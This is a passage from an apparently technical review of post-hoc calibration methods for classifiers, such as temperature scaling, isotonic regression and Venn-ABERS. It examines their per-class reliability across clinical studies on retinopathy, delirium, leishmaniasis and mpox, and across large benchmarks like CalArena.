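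With new patients, both calibrators more than doubled the ensembles' calibration error. Intervals of one standard deviation should contain the true pressure 68% of the time. The smaller network's intervals did so 67.6% of the time before temperature scaling and 63.8% afterwards. The average error of the estimates stayed at 12.37 mmHg, so the intervals must have become narrower, by about 8% if the errors are roughly normal. The 45 calibration patients were apparently easier to predict than the 144 test patients, so the scaling factor fitted to them made the model overconfident about the test patients.

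The single factor fitted on the calibration set depends mainly on how hard the patients are to predict, and the set's 16,200 segments come from only 45 patients. Conformal prediction did no better, despite its coverage guarantee. It widens or narrows intervals until they cover the calibration outcomes often enough, but here it reduced the coverage of one set of quantile intervals from 66% to 61%. The guarantee assumes that calibration and test cases are exchangeable, and segments from two separate groups of patients are not.

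Bench and colleagues name this as a possible cause, along with implementation faults, and draw no firm conclusions from the new-patient results. Their caution is reasonable for ranking the methods. But whichever calibrator is best, a good uncalibrated model can lose reliability when its calibration patients are few and unrepresentative.

### Retinal photographs from another country

In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. They trained classifiers to identify cases that need a specialist, and fit temperatures, using 3,662 photographs from an Indian eye hospital. They then tested them on 1,744 photographs of 874 patients from a French hospital with a different camera. Cases that need a specialist made up 41% of the Indian photographs and 26% of the French ones.

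Each classifier was a small network on top of a large pretrained one whose weights stayed fixed. Among the large networks, MedSigLIP was pretrained on medical images paired with text, RETFound on unlabelled retinal images, and EfficientNet-B0 on everyday photographs.

| | ECE in India, before and after temperature scaling | ECE in France, before and after | AUC in France |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.015 / 0.014 | 0.113 / 0.109 | 0.915 |
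| RETFound | 0.021 / 0.018 | 0.084 / 0.086 | 0.697 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.024 / 0.022 | 0.163 / 0.149 | 0.745 |

The fitted temperatures were 1.11, 1.02 and 1.28, close to 1 because the classifiers were already well calibrated in India. On the French photographs, confidence exceeded accuracy by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points in most bins. Temperatures fitted on Indian patients contain no information about this gap and, unsurprisingly, did not close it.

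RETFound had the lowest ECE in France, but this does not make it the most trustworthy model. Its Brier score was 0.185, barely better than the 0.193 from always forecasting 26%, the share of positive cases in France. Its forecasts gave almost no useful information about individual French patients, and ECE does not measure this.

Poyrazer and colleagues report results by class only for a harder task with five grades of severity, and those results measure classification, not calibration. Of the 270 photographs with mild disease in the French set, RETFound and EfficientNet-B0 classified none correctly, and MedSigLIP classified 15% correctly. Temperature scaling leaves the predicted grades unchanged, so it neither caused these errors nor could fix them. The five-grade ECE was at most 0.039 in India, but in France it was above 0.2 for both MedSigLIP and RETFound.

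### Delirium after surgery

Calibration can hold up at a new hospital. *SURGE-ahead postoperative delirium prediction* (Kocar, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing model for delirium, a state of acute confusion common in older people after an operation. The linear model uses information such as age, frailty, medication and memory test results. Of the 173 patients in the new study, 50 developed delirium.

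The study compared three sets of probabilities. The first came from the original Platt scaling, with the factor and offset fitted on the earlier data. The other two came from a new Platt fit and a Venn-ABERS predictor, both fitted to the new patients. To avoid testing on the calibration data, each patient's probabilities in these two sets were computed from the other 172 patients.

| | Brier score (95% interval) | Log loss (95% interval) |
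|---|---|---|
| Original Platt scaling | 0.14 (0.11–0.18) | 0.44 (0.36–0.53) |
| New Platt scaling | 0.14 (0.11–0.18) | 0.45 (0.37–0.55) |
| Venn-ABERS, merged | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) | 0.45 (0.38–0.54) |

The differences are far smaller than the uncertainty. Always predicting the delirium rate would give a Brier score of 0.21 and a log loss of 0.60, so the original model transferred well and a new calibrator had little to correct. These results don't show how well Venn-ABERS would work on a miscalibrated model.

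Kocar and colleagues give no results by class, and they note that the study had few high-risk patients, who matter most for prevention. They still recommend Venn-ABERS for the assurance it offers, though the theorem covers only one of the two probabilities the method produces, not the merged probability in the table. Their description of the method as an isotonic regression "on each class" may also mislead, because the method does not calibrate the two classes separately.

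### Leishmaniasis slides

*A lightweight deep learning framework for reliable microscopy-based diagnosis of cutaneous leishmaniasis* (Ahmed, Mwalili and Elbashir, 2026) tests isotonic regression in the diagnosis of a skin disease caused by a parasite that sandflies transmit. A network marks the pixels of a microscope image that look like parasites, and a single number summarises these marks as the probability of infection. Isotonic regression greatly improved calibration, cutting the ECE from 0.120 to 0.023, but it also cut specificity from 1.00 to 0.56, which looks like a serious loss.

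The paper does not report how many test images were free of parasites, but the number can be calculated from its confidence intervals. When all $n$ cases are correct, the lower limit of the 95% interval used in the paper is $n/(n+3.84)$. For the uncalibrated model's specificity, this limit is 0.701, so $n=9$. The same formula gives 143 or 144 infected images, and the other published percentages fit 143. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct all the counts.

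| 143 infected and 9 clean images | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected images detected | 126 | 126 | 141 | 143 |
| Clean images cleared | 9 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| "Infected" is right | 126 of 126 | 126 of 126 | 141 of 145 | 143 of 152 |
| "Clean" is right | 9 of 26 | 9 of 26 | 5 of 7 | never predicted |
| ECE | 0.120 | 0.156 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
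| Brier score | 0.089 | 0.084 | 0.030 | 0.039 |

The fall in specificity amounts to four images, and the 95% interval for specificity after isotonic regression runs from 0.27 to 0.81. A prediction of "clean" became more trustworthy, as it was wrong for two of seven images after recalibration, compared with 17 of 26 before.

The new balance favours catching infections because Ahmed and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 on a test set in which 94% of the images are infected. They describe this shift as deliberate, but they did not choose it. Even a fairly clean-looking image in this set is more likely than not to be infected, so a calibrated model should classify it as infected.

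These probabilities are hard to use elsewhere because they depend on the share of infected images in the test mixture. In the full dataset, 138 of the 292 images are infected. If infected images look the same in both settings, and so do uninfected ones, an image with a 50% probability of infection in the test mixture would have only about a 5% probability in the full dataset. A clinic with a smaller share of infected patients would need to adjust the probabilities for its own infection rate or recalibrate.

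The uncalibrated model's probabilities of infection were too low, especially at the bottom of the range. Temperature scaling cannot correct such a shift, so 17 infected images stayed below 0.5, and the ECE rose. Platt scaling corrected the overall level of the probabilities but predicted infection for every image.

Two inconsistencies weaken the study further. The study cannot have tested 143 different infected slides, because the whole dataset has only 138. The pixel counts for the test set add up to exactly 608 images, about a fifth of the roughly 3,000 images the researchers made by rotating, flipping and recolouring the originals. The 152 test cases therefore probably include altered copies, although the paper states otherwise. If they do, the intervals above are too narrow.

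The second problem is the uncalibrated baseline. Ahmed and colleagues write that they scored each image by its highest pixel probability, but their "uncalibrated" results match a different rule, based on the 95th percentile of the pixels. In their comparison of scoring rules, the highest-probability rule has a Brier score of 0.031 with no calibrator, against 0.030 for isotonic regression. Isotonic regression may thus have made up for a poor scoring rule, and a better one would have done nearly as well.

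### Cervical cells

*Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, the cervical cytology study introduced earlier for its unusually low temperatures, reports excellent overall calibration but leaves it untested within the most serious class, cancer. The study covers 962 images, of which 612 are negative, 113 show low-grade changes, 163 show high-grade changes and 74 show cancer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the best network from 0.073 to 0.004, and that of the other two from 0.085 to 0.008 and from 0.083 to 0.013.

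The best network made only three mistakes, classifying two high-grade images as cancer and one cancer image as high-grade. Its cancer predictions were right for 73 of 75 images, and all its predictions of the two mildest classes were right. Those two classes hold three quarters of the images and largely determine the ECE. If the confidence of every cancer prediction were 0.025 too high, this would add only 0.002 to the ECE. The study does not report calibration by class, and with only three errors such figures would be of little use.

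A second study from the same laboratory shows a limit of using calibration as a goal. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) asked which cells a system could classify alone and which it should refer to a specialist. They trained two networks on 917 single-cell images to separate normal from abnormal cells, applied temperature scaling, and compared the better network with the average of the two.

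The averaged model had a higher ECE than the single network, 0.034 against 0.025. Averaging tends to pull confidence away from the extremes, so the mean of two calibrated models is often underconfident. The averaged model also missed 14 abnormal cells, against ten for the single network. But its confidence was much better at separating correct predictions from errors. When predictions were sorted by confidence, the averaged model's top 73% contained no errors, whereas the single network's first error came after 18%. For a laboratory that refers uncertain cells, this ordering matters more than the exact probabilities, and with two classes, temperature scaling of a single model cannot change the ordering.

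The probabilities would not carry over to a screening programme, because 74% of the cells in this dataset are abnormal, while most women who attend screening have a negative result.

### Mpox photographs

Temperature scaling had mixed effects in a benchmark of models for diagnosing mpox, a viral disease with a rash that resembles chickenpox. Aboshosha, Rehman and colleagues (*AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models*, 2026) used 876 skin photographs, 339 of them of mpox. They ran five-fold cross-validation and kept related photographs in the same fold. A weighted average of seven networks was the most accurate model.

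| Mean ECE over five test parts | Before temperature scaling | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.094 | 0.081 |
| Weighted average of seven networks | 0.114 | 0.104 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.077 | 0.085 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.103 | 0.107 |

The changes in single parts were larger. For the weighted average, the ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.149 in one part and fell from 0.100 to 0.067 in another. Each part had only about 175 test photographs, sorted into 15 bins. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 80% of the time would still have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance if its 175 predictions were spread evenly over eight bins. Differences of 0.01 between means are therefore no reason to prefer either version.

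Aboshosha and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt-Tiny and MobileNetV3-Large were slightly underconfident, with temperatures of about 0.5 to 0.8 in several parts, and that scaling amplified the underconfidence. But a temperature below 1 raises confidence, so it can only reduce underconfidence or turn it into overconfidence. Overconfidence is plausible here because the temperature came from a small validation set of other photographs. The benchmark gives sensitivity and specificity for every network, but calibration only for both classes together.

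## Results on images and in large benchmarks

Most of the clinical studies had few patients or images. Benchmarks built from many image and tabular datasets can compare hundreds of models, so they give a better idea of how temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS predictors perform on average. They are less informative about single classes because most of their results are averaged over all classes. Many of the datasets also have more than two classes, which isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS predictors need an extra step to handle.

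### One fit per class, then rescaling

The usual solution is to treat a problem with $K$ classes as $K$ yes-or-no problems, each asking whether a case belongs to class $k$ or to any other class. For each class, the developer takes the probability $p_k$ that the model gave it on every calibration case, and labels the case 1 if it belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. An isotonic or Venn-ABERS fit to these pairs gives a function $g_k$. The $K$ outputs for a new case rarely add up to one, so the last step divides each of them by their total:

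$$q_k = \frac{g_k(p_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_j(p_j)}$$

The outputs don't add up to one because each function uses only the probability of its own class. With isotonic regression, the totals average exactly one over the calibration set, but the total for a single case can be higher or lower.

Suppose a model classifies 200 photographs as cats, dogs or foxes. It gives 100 of them the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other 100 the probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

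| Cat / dog / fox | First 100 photographs | Other 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.10 / 0.40 |
| Model | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.10 / 0.30 |
| One isotonic fit per class | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.10 (total 0.9) | 0.60 / 0.10 / 0.40 (total 1.1) |
| After rescaling | 0.67 / 0.22 / 0.11 | 0.55 / 0.09 / 0.36 |

Before rescaling, one-against-the-rest calibration is perfect. For example, all 200 photographs have a cat probability of 0.60, and 120 of them show cats. Rescaling makes all six probabilities wrong (three classes for each of the two kinds of photograph). For example, photographs of which 70% show cats now have a cat probability of 67%. But the rescaled probabilities are closer to the true frequencies overall, and the sum of the squared errors over the three classes, averaged over the two kinds of photograph, falls from 0.010 to 0.0026. The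 cat function could not distinguish the two kinds because they had the same cat probability, but dividing by different totals separated them, using information from the other two classes.

Rescaling can also lower the confidence of Venn-ABERS predictors, because merging $p_0$ and $p_1$ pulls each probability towards one half, which raises the small ones. Suppose a photograph clearly belongs to one of ten classes and gets a merged value of 0.98 for it. If each of the other nine classes has 80 calibration cases with the same low score, none of them in the class, the merged value for each is $1/82 = 0.012$. The ten values add up to 1.09, and rescaling cuts the confidence from 0.98 to 0.90. The effect is stronger with more classes and weaker with more calibration data.

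### The dispute over rescaling

Gupta and Ramdas proposed skipping the rescaling. They calibrated each class of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by histogram binning, with four network architectures, and found that class-wise error was far lower without the rescaling.

Resin repeated the comparison on the published predictions and added the Brier score and accuracy, which were missing from the original comparison. Without rescaling, the Brier score was more than twice that of the uncalibrated models. Resin also tested isotonic regression and the smoothed version that interpolates between medians. The table gives averages over seven networks, with CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second in each cell. The first three columns are also averaged over classes and multiplied by 100.

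| | Brier score | Class-wise miscalibration | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.781 / 0.327 | 0.063 / 0.039 | 8.282 / 0.702 | 95.1% / 77.5% |
| Binning | 1.832 / 0.865 | 0.009 / 0.003 | 7.177 / 0.128 | 89.0% / 48.3% |
| Binning, rescaled | 1.237 / 0.532 | 0.070 / 0.036 | 7.833 / 0.494 | 89.0% / 48.3% |
| Isotonic | 0.779 / 0.333 | 0.027 / 0.021 | 8.248 / 0.677 | 95.0% / 77.0% |
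| Isotonic, rescaled | 0.770 / 0.324 | 0.047 / 0.034 | 8.277 / 0.699 | 95.0% / 77.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic | 0.769 / 0.323 | 0.051 / 0.035 | 8.282 / 0.702 | 95.0% / 77.3% |
| Smoothed isotonic, rescaled | 0.764 / 0.320 | 0.047 / 0.033 | 8.283 / 0.703 | 95.0% / 77.3% |

The results in the second column confirm what Gupta and Ramdas found. Binning nearly removes the class-wise error, and rescaling brings it back, to slightly above the uncalibrated level on CIFAR-10. The pattern is milder for isotonic regression, which more than halves the class-wise error on CIFAR-10 before rescaling undoes just over half of that gain. But rescaling also restores almost all of the discrimination lost to the flat steps, so the Brier score improves, as in the example with the photographs.

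Binning causes the extra misclassifications by giving several classes the same value. Skipping the rescaling does not affect accuracy, because dividing all of an image's probabilities by the same number cannot change which one is highest. Each class of CIFAR-100 makes up 1% of the images. If the top bin of each class held 5% of the images, no class could get a probability above 0.2, and an average image would fall into the top bins of five classes at once, leaving them nearly tied. Ties like these probably explain most of the drop in accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%.

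The two sides also disagree about what a class probability is for. Resin asks how anyone could interpret probabilities that do not add up to one, or base a decision on them. For a decision about one class alone, such as whether to order a scan for one disease, the probabilities need not add up to one, and the unrescaled value matches the observed frequency. Choosing between several diseases requires comparable probabilities. When measured against an estimate of full calibration in Resin's appendix, the miscalibration of unrescaled binning on CIFAR-10 is 0.604 instead of 0.009, about ten times that of the uncalibrated models.

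Rescaled, smoothed isotonic regression had the best Brier score on both datasets, but improved on the uncalibrated networks by only about 2%. Miscalibration accounted for just 8% of the uncalibrated Brier score on CIFAR-10 and 12% on CIFAR-100, so there was little to gain. The networks had been trained with the Brier score or with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy cases, and both tend to produce better-calibrated models than the usual log loss. Resin's class-wise figures are averages over ten or 100 classes, so they do not show whether any single class got worse.

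### Calibrating only the predicted class

Johansson, Löfström and Boström (2021), in *Calibrating Multi-Class Models*, calibrated only the probability that the model's predicted class is correct. Their method treats the predicted class as "positive" and all the others as "negative", then applies Platt scaling or a Venn-ABERS predictor. Calibration cannot change accuracy because the method keeps the model's prediction, and it returns only one probability per case, so there is no set of class probabilities that must sum to one.

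The tests used 20 tabular datasets with three to 11 classes. Venn-ABERS reduced the average ECE from 0.140 to 0.027 for decision trees, from 0.071 to 0.030 for random forests (averages of many trees), and from 0.084 to 0.038 for XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the last. Platt scaling did about as well. But accuracy fell by one to two percentage points, because the calibrated models were trained on only two thirds of the labelled data.

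Keeping the predicted class can contradict the recalibrated probabilities. In a three-class example from Johansson and colleagues, XGBoost predicts "high" and the Venn-ABERS pair for that class is 0.00 and 0.21. If its probability is at most 0.21, one of the other two classes must have a probability of at least 0.39, so "high" can't be the most probable class. A method that recalibrated all three classes could have changed the prediction. Johansson and colleagues computed the ECE over all predicted classes together, so the study doesn't show how the method affects each class.

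### How CalArena scores a calibrator

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of post-hoc calibrators. It contains nearly 2,000 experiments (its seven benchmarks add up to 1,791), each pairing a trained model with a dataset. The calibrators are fitted on one part of the model's predictions and tested on another, with the same settings in every experiment.

The main score is the fall in the Brier score on the test cases. For a model $f$ and a calibrator $g$,

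$$\Phi(g) = \mathrm{Brier}(f) - \mathrm{Brier}(g\circ f),$$

so a positive value means that calibration helped. Any improvement comes from better calibration, and discrimination lost by merging outputs counts against the calibrator. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score to the log loss because a single confident error can make the log loss infinite.

They report the ECE but choose not to rank by it, partly because a constant forecast of the class frequencies gets an ECE near zero, as it did in the cohort of 1,000 patients. Among the 21 classifiers that Manokhin and Grønhaug compared, the one that always forecasts the class frequencies scored best on an index derived from the ECE.

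The other reason is that ECE computed with bins favours calibrators that use bins. On CalArena's largest benchmark, which has 832 two-class experiments, histogram binning with equally full bins had the best ECE of the 20 entries and the worst Brier score. Isotonic regression also benefits. It lowered ECE by 1.81 percentage points, against 0.67 for temperature scaling, but the two methods improved the Brier score almost equally, by 0.0023 and 0.0024.

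The most extreme example is ImageNet, where histogram binning with equally full bins lowered the ECE by 2.8 points and accuracy by 74 points. CalArena uses ten bins per class, so each class's top bin holds a tenth of the images, but only a thousandth of the images belong to that class. The recalibrated probability of a class therefore can't exceed about 0.01. An average image is in the top bin of 100 classes, and the predicted class is almost a random choice among them. The ECE falls because confidence and accuracy are now both very low.

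The overall Brier score can improve while calibration worsens in one class, as happened with temperature scaling on the cohort. CalArena does not report calibration for individual classes.

### The three calibrators in CalArena

Two of the benchmarks, both called TabRepo, use mostly classical models on tabular data. Two others, called TabArena, use recent neural networks for tabular data, including large pretrained ones. The remaining three use images:

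- The two-class image benchmark has breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays for pneumonia, and CIFAR-10 photographs regrouped into animals and machines.
- The multiclass image benchmark has CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, bird species, skin lesions and retinal scans.
- The last benchmark has only ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes.

The table gives the average improvement in Brier score, multiplied by 100, and the rank among 20 entries (10 for ImageNet). The uncalibrated model is one of the entries, and its improvement is zero by definition.

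| Benchmark (experiments) | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Venn-ABERS, merged | Place of the uncalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes (832) | 0.24 (11th) | 0.23 (12th) | 0.28 (9th) | 18th |
| TabArena, two classes (314) | 0.14 (11th) | 0.15 (10th) | 0.16 (9th) | 17th |
| Images, two classes (13) | 2.81 (12th) | 3.02 (8th) | 3.48 (1st) | 20th |
| TabRepo, multiclass (520) | 0.41 (11th) | 0.45 (8th) | 0.06 (13th) | 15th |
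| TabArena, multiclass (84) | −0.02 (10th) | −0.06 (11th) | −0.30 (16th) | 6th |
| Images, multiclass (20) | 4.09 (8th) | 4.16 (6th) | 4.13 (7th) | 18th |
| ImageNet (8) | 0.32 (3rd) | −1.46 (8th) | not tested | 6th |

Recalibration helped far more on images than on tabular data, where the uncalibrated models were already good. On both two-class tabular benchmarks, the 95% intervals around the improvements from all three methods include zero. On the multiclass images, the three methods performed almost equally well.

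The rankings depend on how results are averaged. CalArena's main ranking uses the win rate, the share of other entries that a method beats in each experiment. Venn-ABERS came fourth by win rate on the two-class images, although it had the largest average improvement. The two-class image benchmark covers only three datasets, and the intervals for Venn-ABERS (3.48 ± 1.65) and temperature scaling (2.81 ± 1.45) overlap heavily. On the multiclass TabRepo data, Venn-ABERS had a small average gain but was worse than no calibration by win rate. On the multiclass TabArena data, its average improvement was clearly negative.

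Venn-ABERS performs worse with several classes than with two, probably because merging and rescaling together make its predictions too cautious. The ECE figures fit this explanation. With two classes, Venn-ABERS and isotonic regression both improved the ECE on tabular data. With more classes, isotonic regression still improved it, by 1.34 points on TabRepo and 0.20 on TabArena, while Venn-ABERS worsened it by 0.10 and 0.98 points respectively. Berta and colleagues do not investigate the cause, and confirming it would require a comparison with unmerged or unrescaled versions.

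Temperature scaling improved average log loss on all seven benchmarks, while isotonic regression worsened it on all seven, probably by assigning probabilities of exactly 0. The increase was largest on ImageNet, at 4.6. Centred isotonic regression, whose smoothing does not remove these zeros, also worsened average log loss on all seven.

Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth calibrators beat those with steps, and cite centred versus plain isotonic regression as an example. Centred isotonic regression gave the larger average improvement in Brier score on the four tabular benchmarks and on ImageNet. Plain isotonic regression was slightly better on the other two image benchmarks, with average improvements of 3.02 against 2.60 and 4.16 against 4.08.

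On ImageNet, every method that fits each class against the rest made the models worse, except Platt scaling, which has only two parameters per class. A calibration set of 25,000 images would contain only 25 of each class, too few to fit a step function reliably. Temperature scaling fits its single parameter on all the images, and it came third.

CalArena contains indirect evidence about reliability within classes. With two classes, Platt scaling differs from temperature scaling only by an offset. Any extra gain from the offset suggests that the errors for the two classes had opposite signs, as they did in the cohort. On the two-class images, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 3.39 and temperature scaling by 2.81. On the two-class TabArena data, the improvements were 0.25 and 0.14. So temperature scaling typically left some such error, but the wide intervals make its size uncertain.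 Vector scaling, which corrects each class separately, had a similar advantage over temperature scaling on multiclass images (4.83 against 4.09) and none on ImageNet.

### Strong and weak tabular models

Manokhin and Grønhaug tested calibrators on 21 classifiers across two-class tasks from TabArena. They compared isotonic regression, Platt scaling, Venn-ABERS predictors, beta calibration (a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling) and a newer method called Pearsonify. They did not test temperature scaling. Venn-ABERS lowered the log loss by 14.2% on average and the Brier score by 4.1%. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% but slightly raised the log loss.

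Venn-ABERS improved the Brier score in only 54% of runs and isotonic regression in 53%, so these averages come from large gains in some runs. Several of the best models, including CatBoost (which, like XGBoost, builds trees in sequence), ranked higher uncalibrated than in any calibrated version.

Manokhin (2026) uses the same results in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* to argue that developers should calibrate only models that discriminate well but are poorly calibrated. The paper measures calibration with Spiegelhalter's Z, the number of standard deviations between the Brier score and its expected value if the stated probabilities were true. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The table shows how Venn-ABERS affected three programs that build trees in sequence.

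| | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of Z before calibration | 8.70 | 5.61 | 1.88 |
| Change in log loss | −12.6% | −6.5% | +2.1% |
| Change in Brier score | −5.0% | −1.5% | +2.2% |
| Runs in which the Brier score improved | 67% | 43% | 18% |

Models with worse original calibration improved more after recalibration, and the best-calibrated model got worse. This agrees with CalArena, where calibrators helped most on images and did not help the multiclass TabArena models.

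The harm to good models is less certain, because the calibrated versions were trained on less data. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration cases out of the training set and acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute changes to the calibrator. The AUC fell by 0.6 to 0.7% for all three programs, which could be due to the smaller training set or to the ties that isotonic fits produce. CatBoost's loss of 2% may also be partly due to the smaller training set. CalArena avoids this problem by comparing the same trained model with and without a calibrator.

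Manokhin also calls temperature scaling the mildest of the five calibrators in the original study, but that study did not include it. Another small inconsistency is that a second table gives XGBoost's fall in log loss as 10.8%, not 12.6%, for what appears to be the same comparison.

Neither paper reports calibration for a single class, and Spiegelhalter's Z cannot detect a difference in calibration between two classes. For a two-class model, its formula only compares confidence with the share of correct predictions, regardless of which class the model predicts. In the cohort, temperature scaling changes Z from −2.8 to exactly zero, a perfect result on this test, although the recalibrated model's positive predictions are overconfident by 0.160.

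### Studies that measured a single class

Gupta and Ramdas measured predicted-class reliability on CIFAR-10 for four networks, before and after temperature scaling. The predicted-class ECE was often two to three times the ordinary ECE, depending on the network and the number of bins, and it remained clearly higher after scaling. The difference also appeared among confident predictions. In one network, 92% of the test images had a confidence above 0.9. For these images, confidence and accuracy differed by about 0.01 overall, but by about 0.05 for one predicted class, which made up about 8% of all test images.

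Some of the excess is probably sampling noise, because splitting the images by class leaves fewer in each bin, and chance differences then add up instead of cancelling. The gap of 0.05 for a class with about 800 images is too large to be noise alone. Temperature scaling leaves real calibration errors in some classes of a standard image dataset, but these results do not show that it created them.

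Johansson, Löfström and Sönströd (2023), in *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers*, predicted machine failures, which make up only 339 of the 10,000 cases, from six measurements such as temperature, torque and tool wear. They calibrated three kinds of model, using cross-validation repeated ten times, and calculated the calibration error twice, once for the failure probabilities of all cases and once for only the cases in which the model predicted a failure. The second error measures predicted-class reliability for failures, the class that matters to the user.

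| | All cases: decision tree / random forest / XGBoost | Predicted failures: decision tree / random forest / XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.012 / 0.007 / 0.006 | 0.086 / 0.147 / 0.036 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.001 / 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.022 / 0.024 / 0.032 |
| Venn-ABERS, merged | 0.001 / 0.003 / 0.005 | 0.016 / 0.026 / 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | 0.002 / 0.003 / 0.002 | 0.045 / 0.044 / 0.039 |

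Before calibration, all three models looked excellent by overall calibration error. But when the random forest predicted a failure, its probability was off by 0.147 on average. It predicted failure in only 2.3% of cases, so these errors added just 0.003 to the overall error.

Isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS removed most of this error for the decision tree and the random forest, and a little of it for XGBoost. They corrected both the decision tree, which was overconfident about failures, and the random forest, which was too cautious. This is evidence that a calibrator can be fitted to the whole population without sacrificing reliability in the smaller class. The errors of an isotonic fit sum to zero within each step, so the many healthy machines with low scores cannot offset errors among the few machines with high scores.

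In contrast, Platt scaling on XGBoost lowered the overall error from 0.006 to 0.002 but slightly raised the error for predicted failures, from 0.036 to 0.039. The rise is too small to mean much, because each repetition had only about 250 predicted failures. For the same reason, the study can't show whether isotonic regression or Venn-ABERS is better for the rare class. It did not test temperature scaling.

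Better probabilities did not always lead to more detected failures. At a threshold of 0.5, isotonic regression lowered the share of failures that the decision tree caught from 64.5% to 58.8%, so it missed about 19 more of the 339 failures. For the random forest, the share rose from 61.6% to 63.4%, but more of its alarms were false. Johansson and colleagues attribute these shifts to the correction of overconfident and overcautious models, though the calibrated models also had less training data. A missed failure usually costs much more than an unnecessary inspection, so a factory would set the threshold well below 0.5.

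## Recalibrating each class separately

A single temperature could not correct the model's probabilities on the cohort, because the model was underconfident in its negative predictions and overconfident in its positive ones. Several methods can correct both errors by giving each class its own parameters, but this leaves fewer calibration cases for fitting each parameter and fewer test cases for checking each class.

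### A temperature for each predicted class

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, fit one temperature $T_k$ for each class $k$ that the model predicts. If the predicted class of case $i$ is $\hat y_i$, the new probabilities are

$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}/T_{\hat y_i}}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_{il}/T_{\hat y_i}}}.$$

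They choose $T_k$ so that, among the calibration cases predicted as class $k$, mean confidence equals the share of correct predictions. In the cohort, the two conditions are

$$\frac{2}{T_{\text{neg}}} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.944, \qquad \frac{2}{T_{\text{pos}}} = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.099,$$

which give temperatures of 0.68 and 1.82.

| | One temperature | One per predicted class |
|---|---|---|
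| Temperature for negative / positive predictions | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 1.82 |
| Gap for negative predictions | 0.040 | 0 |
| Gap for positive predictions | 0.160 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.303 | 0.271 |

The log loss is now as low as with isotonic regression.

Like ordinary temperature scaling, this method never changes the predicted class. With two classes, it also preserves the ranking of patients by probability of disease, so the AUC stays the same. The ranking by confidence can change. In the cohort, all 1,000 patients had the same confidence before recalibration. The change is useful there because the positive predictions, which are wrong more often, now have lower confidence than the negative ones.

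The method matches only the average confidence for each predicted class, so errors at high and low confidence can still cancel within a class. It also cannot lower confidence below $1/K$. In the altered cohort, where only 90 of the 200 positive predictions were right, the confidence should have been 0.45, but no temperature could bring it below 0.5.

### Vector and matrix scaling

Vector scaling gives each class its own factor and offset, and matrix scaling also lets the logit of one class affect the others:

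$$\text{vector: } z'_k = v_k z_k + b_k, \qquad \text{matrix: } z'_k = \sum_{j} W_{kj} z_j + b_k .$$

The softmax then turns the new logits $z'_k$ into probabilities. Both methods can change the predicted class, because they can raise one logit above another.

| | Parameters for $K$ classes | With 100 classes | Can change the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 1 | 1 | No |
| One temperature per predicted class | $K$ | 100 | No |
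| Vector scaling | $2K$ | 200 | Yes |
| Matrix scaling | $K(K+1)$ | 10,100 | Yes |

With two classes whose logits add up to zero, vector scaling multiplies the positive-minus-negative logit by a factor and adds an offset. In the cohort, a factor of 1.01 and an offset of −0.92 reproduce the probabilities 0.05 and 0.75 exactly, just as two temperatures do. The two methods disagree about patients in between. At a logit of 0.5, the two temperatures give a 0.57 probability of disease, while vector scaling gives 0.40, which changes the prediction to "healthy". The cohort has no patients with this logit, so it offers no evidence about which probability is right.

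Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling badly overfitted with 100 classes. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, keep the full matrix but penalise its parameters. They apply ordinary temperature scaling first, so that the penalties mean the same for confident and cautious models, and then compute

$$z'_k = (1+v_k)\,z_k + \sum_{j\neq k} M_{kj}\, z_j + b_k .$$

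If $v$, $M$ and $b$ are all zero, this leaves the temperature-scaled model unchanged. The fit minimises the log loss on $n$ calibration cases plus three penalties:

$$\lambda_v \frac{K^{\rho}}{n^{\tau}}\lVert v\rVert + \lambda_b \frac{K^{\rho}}{n^{\tau}}\lVert b\rVert + \lambda_M \frac{(K(K-1))^{\rho}}{n^{\tau}}\lVert M\rVert .$$

The double bars denote the size of each group of parameters, and the other symbols are settings with default values. If all the $\lambda$s and both exponents are 1, then with ten classes and 500 cases the weight is 0.02 on $v$ and $b$ and 0.18 on $M$. With 5,000 cases, the weights are ten times smaller. The method therefore behaves like temperature scaling when data are scarce and like matrix scaling when they are plentiful.

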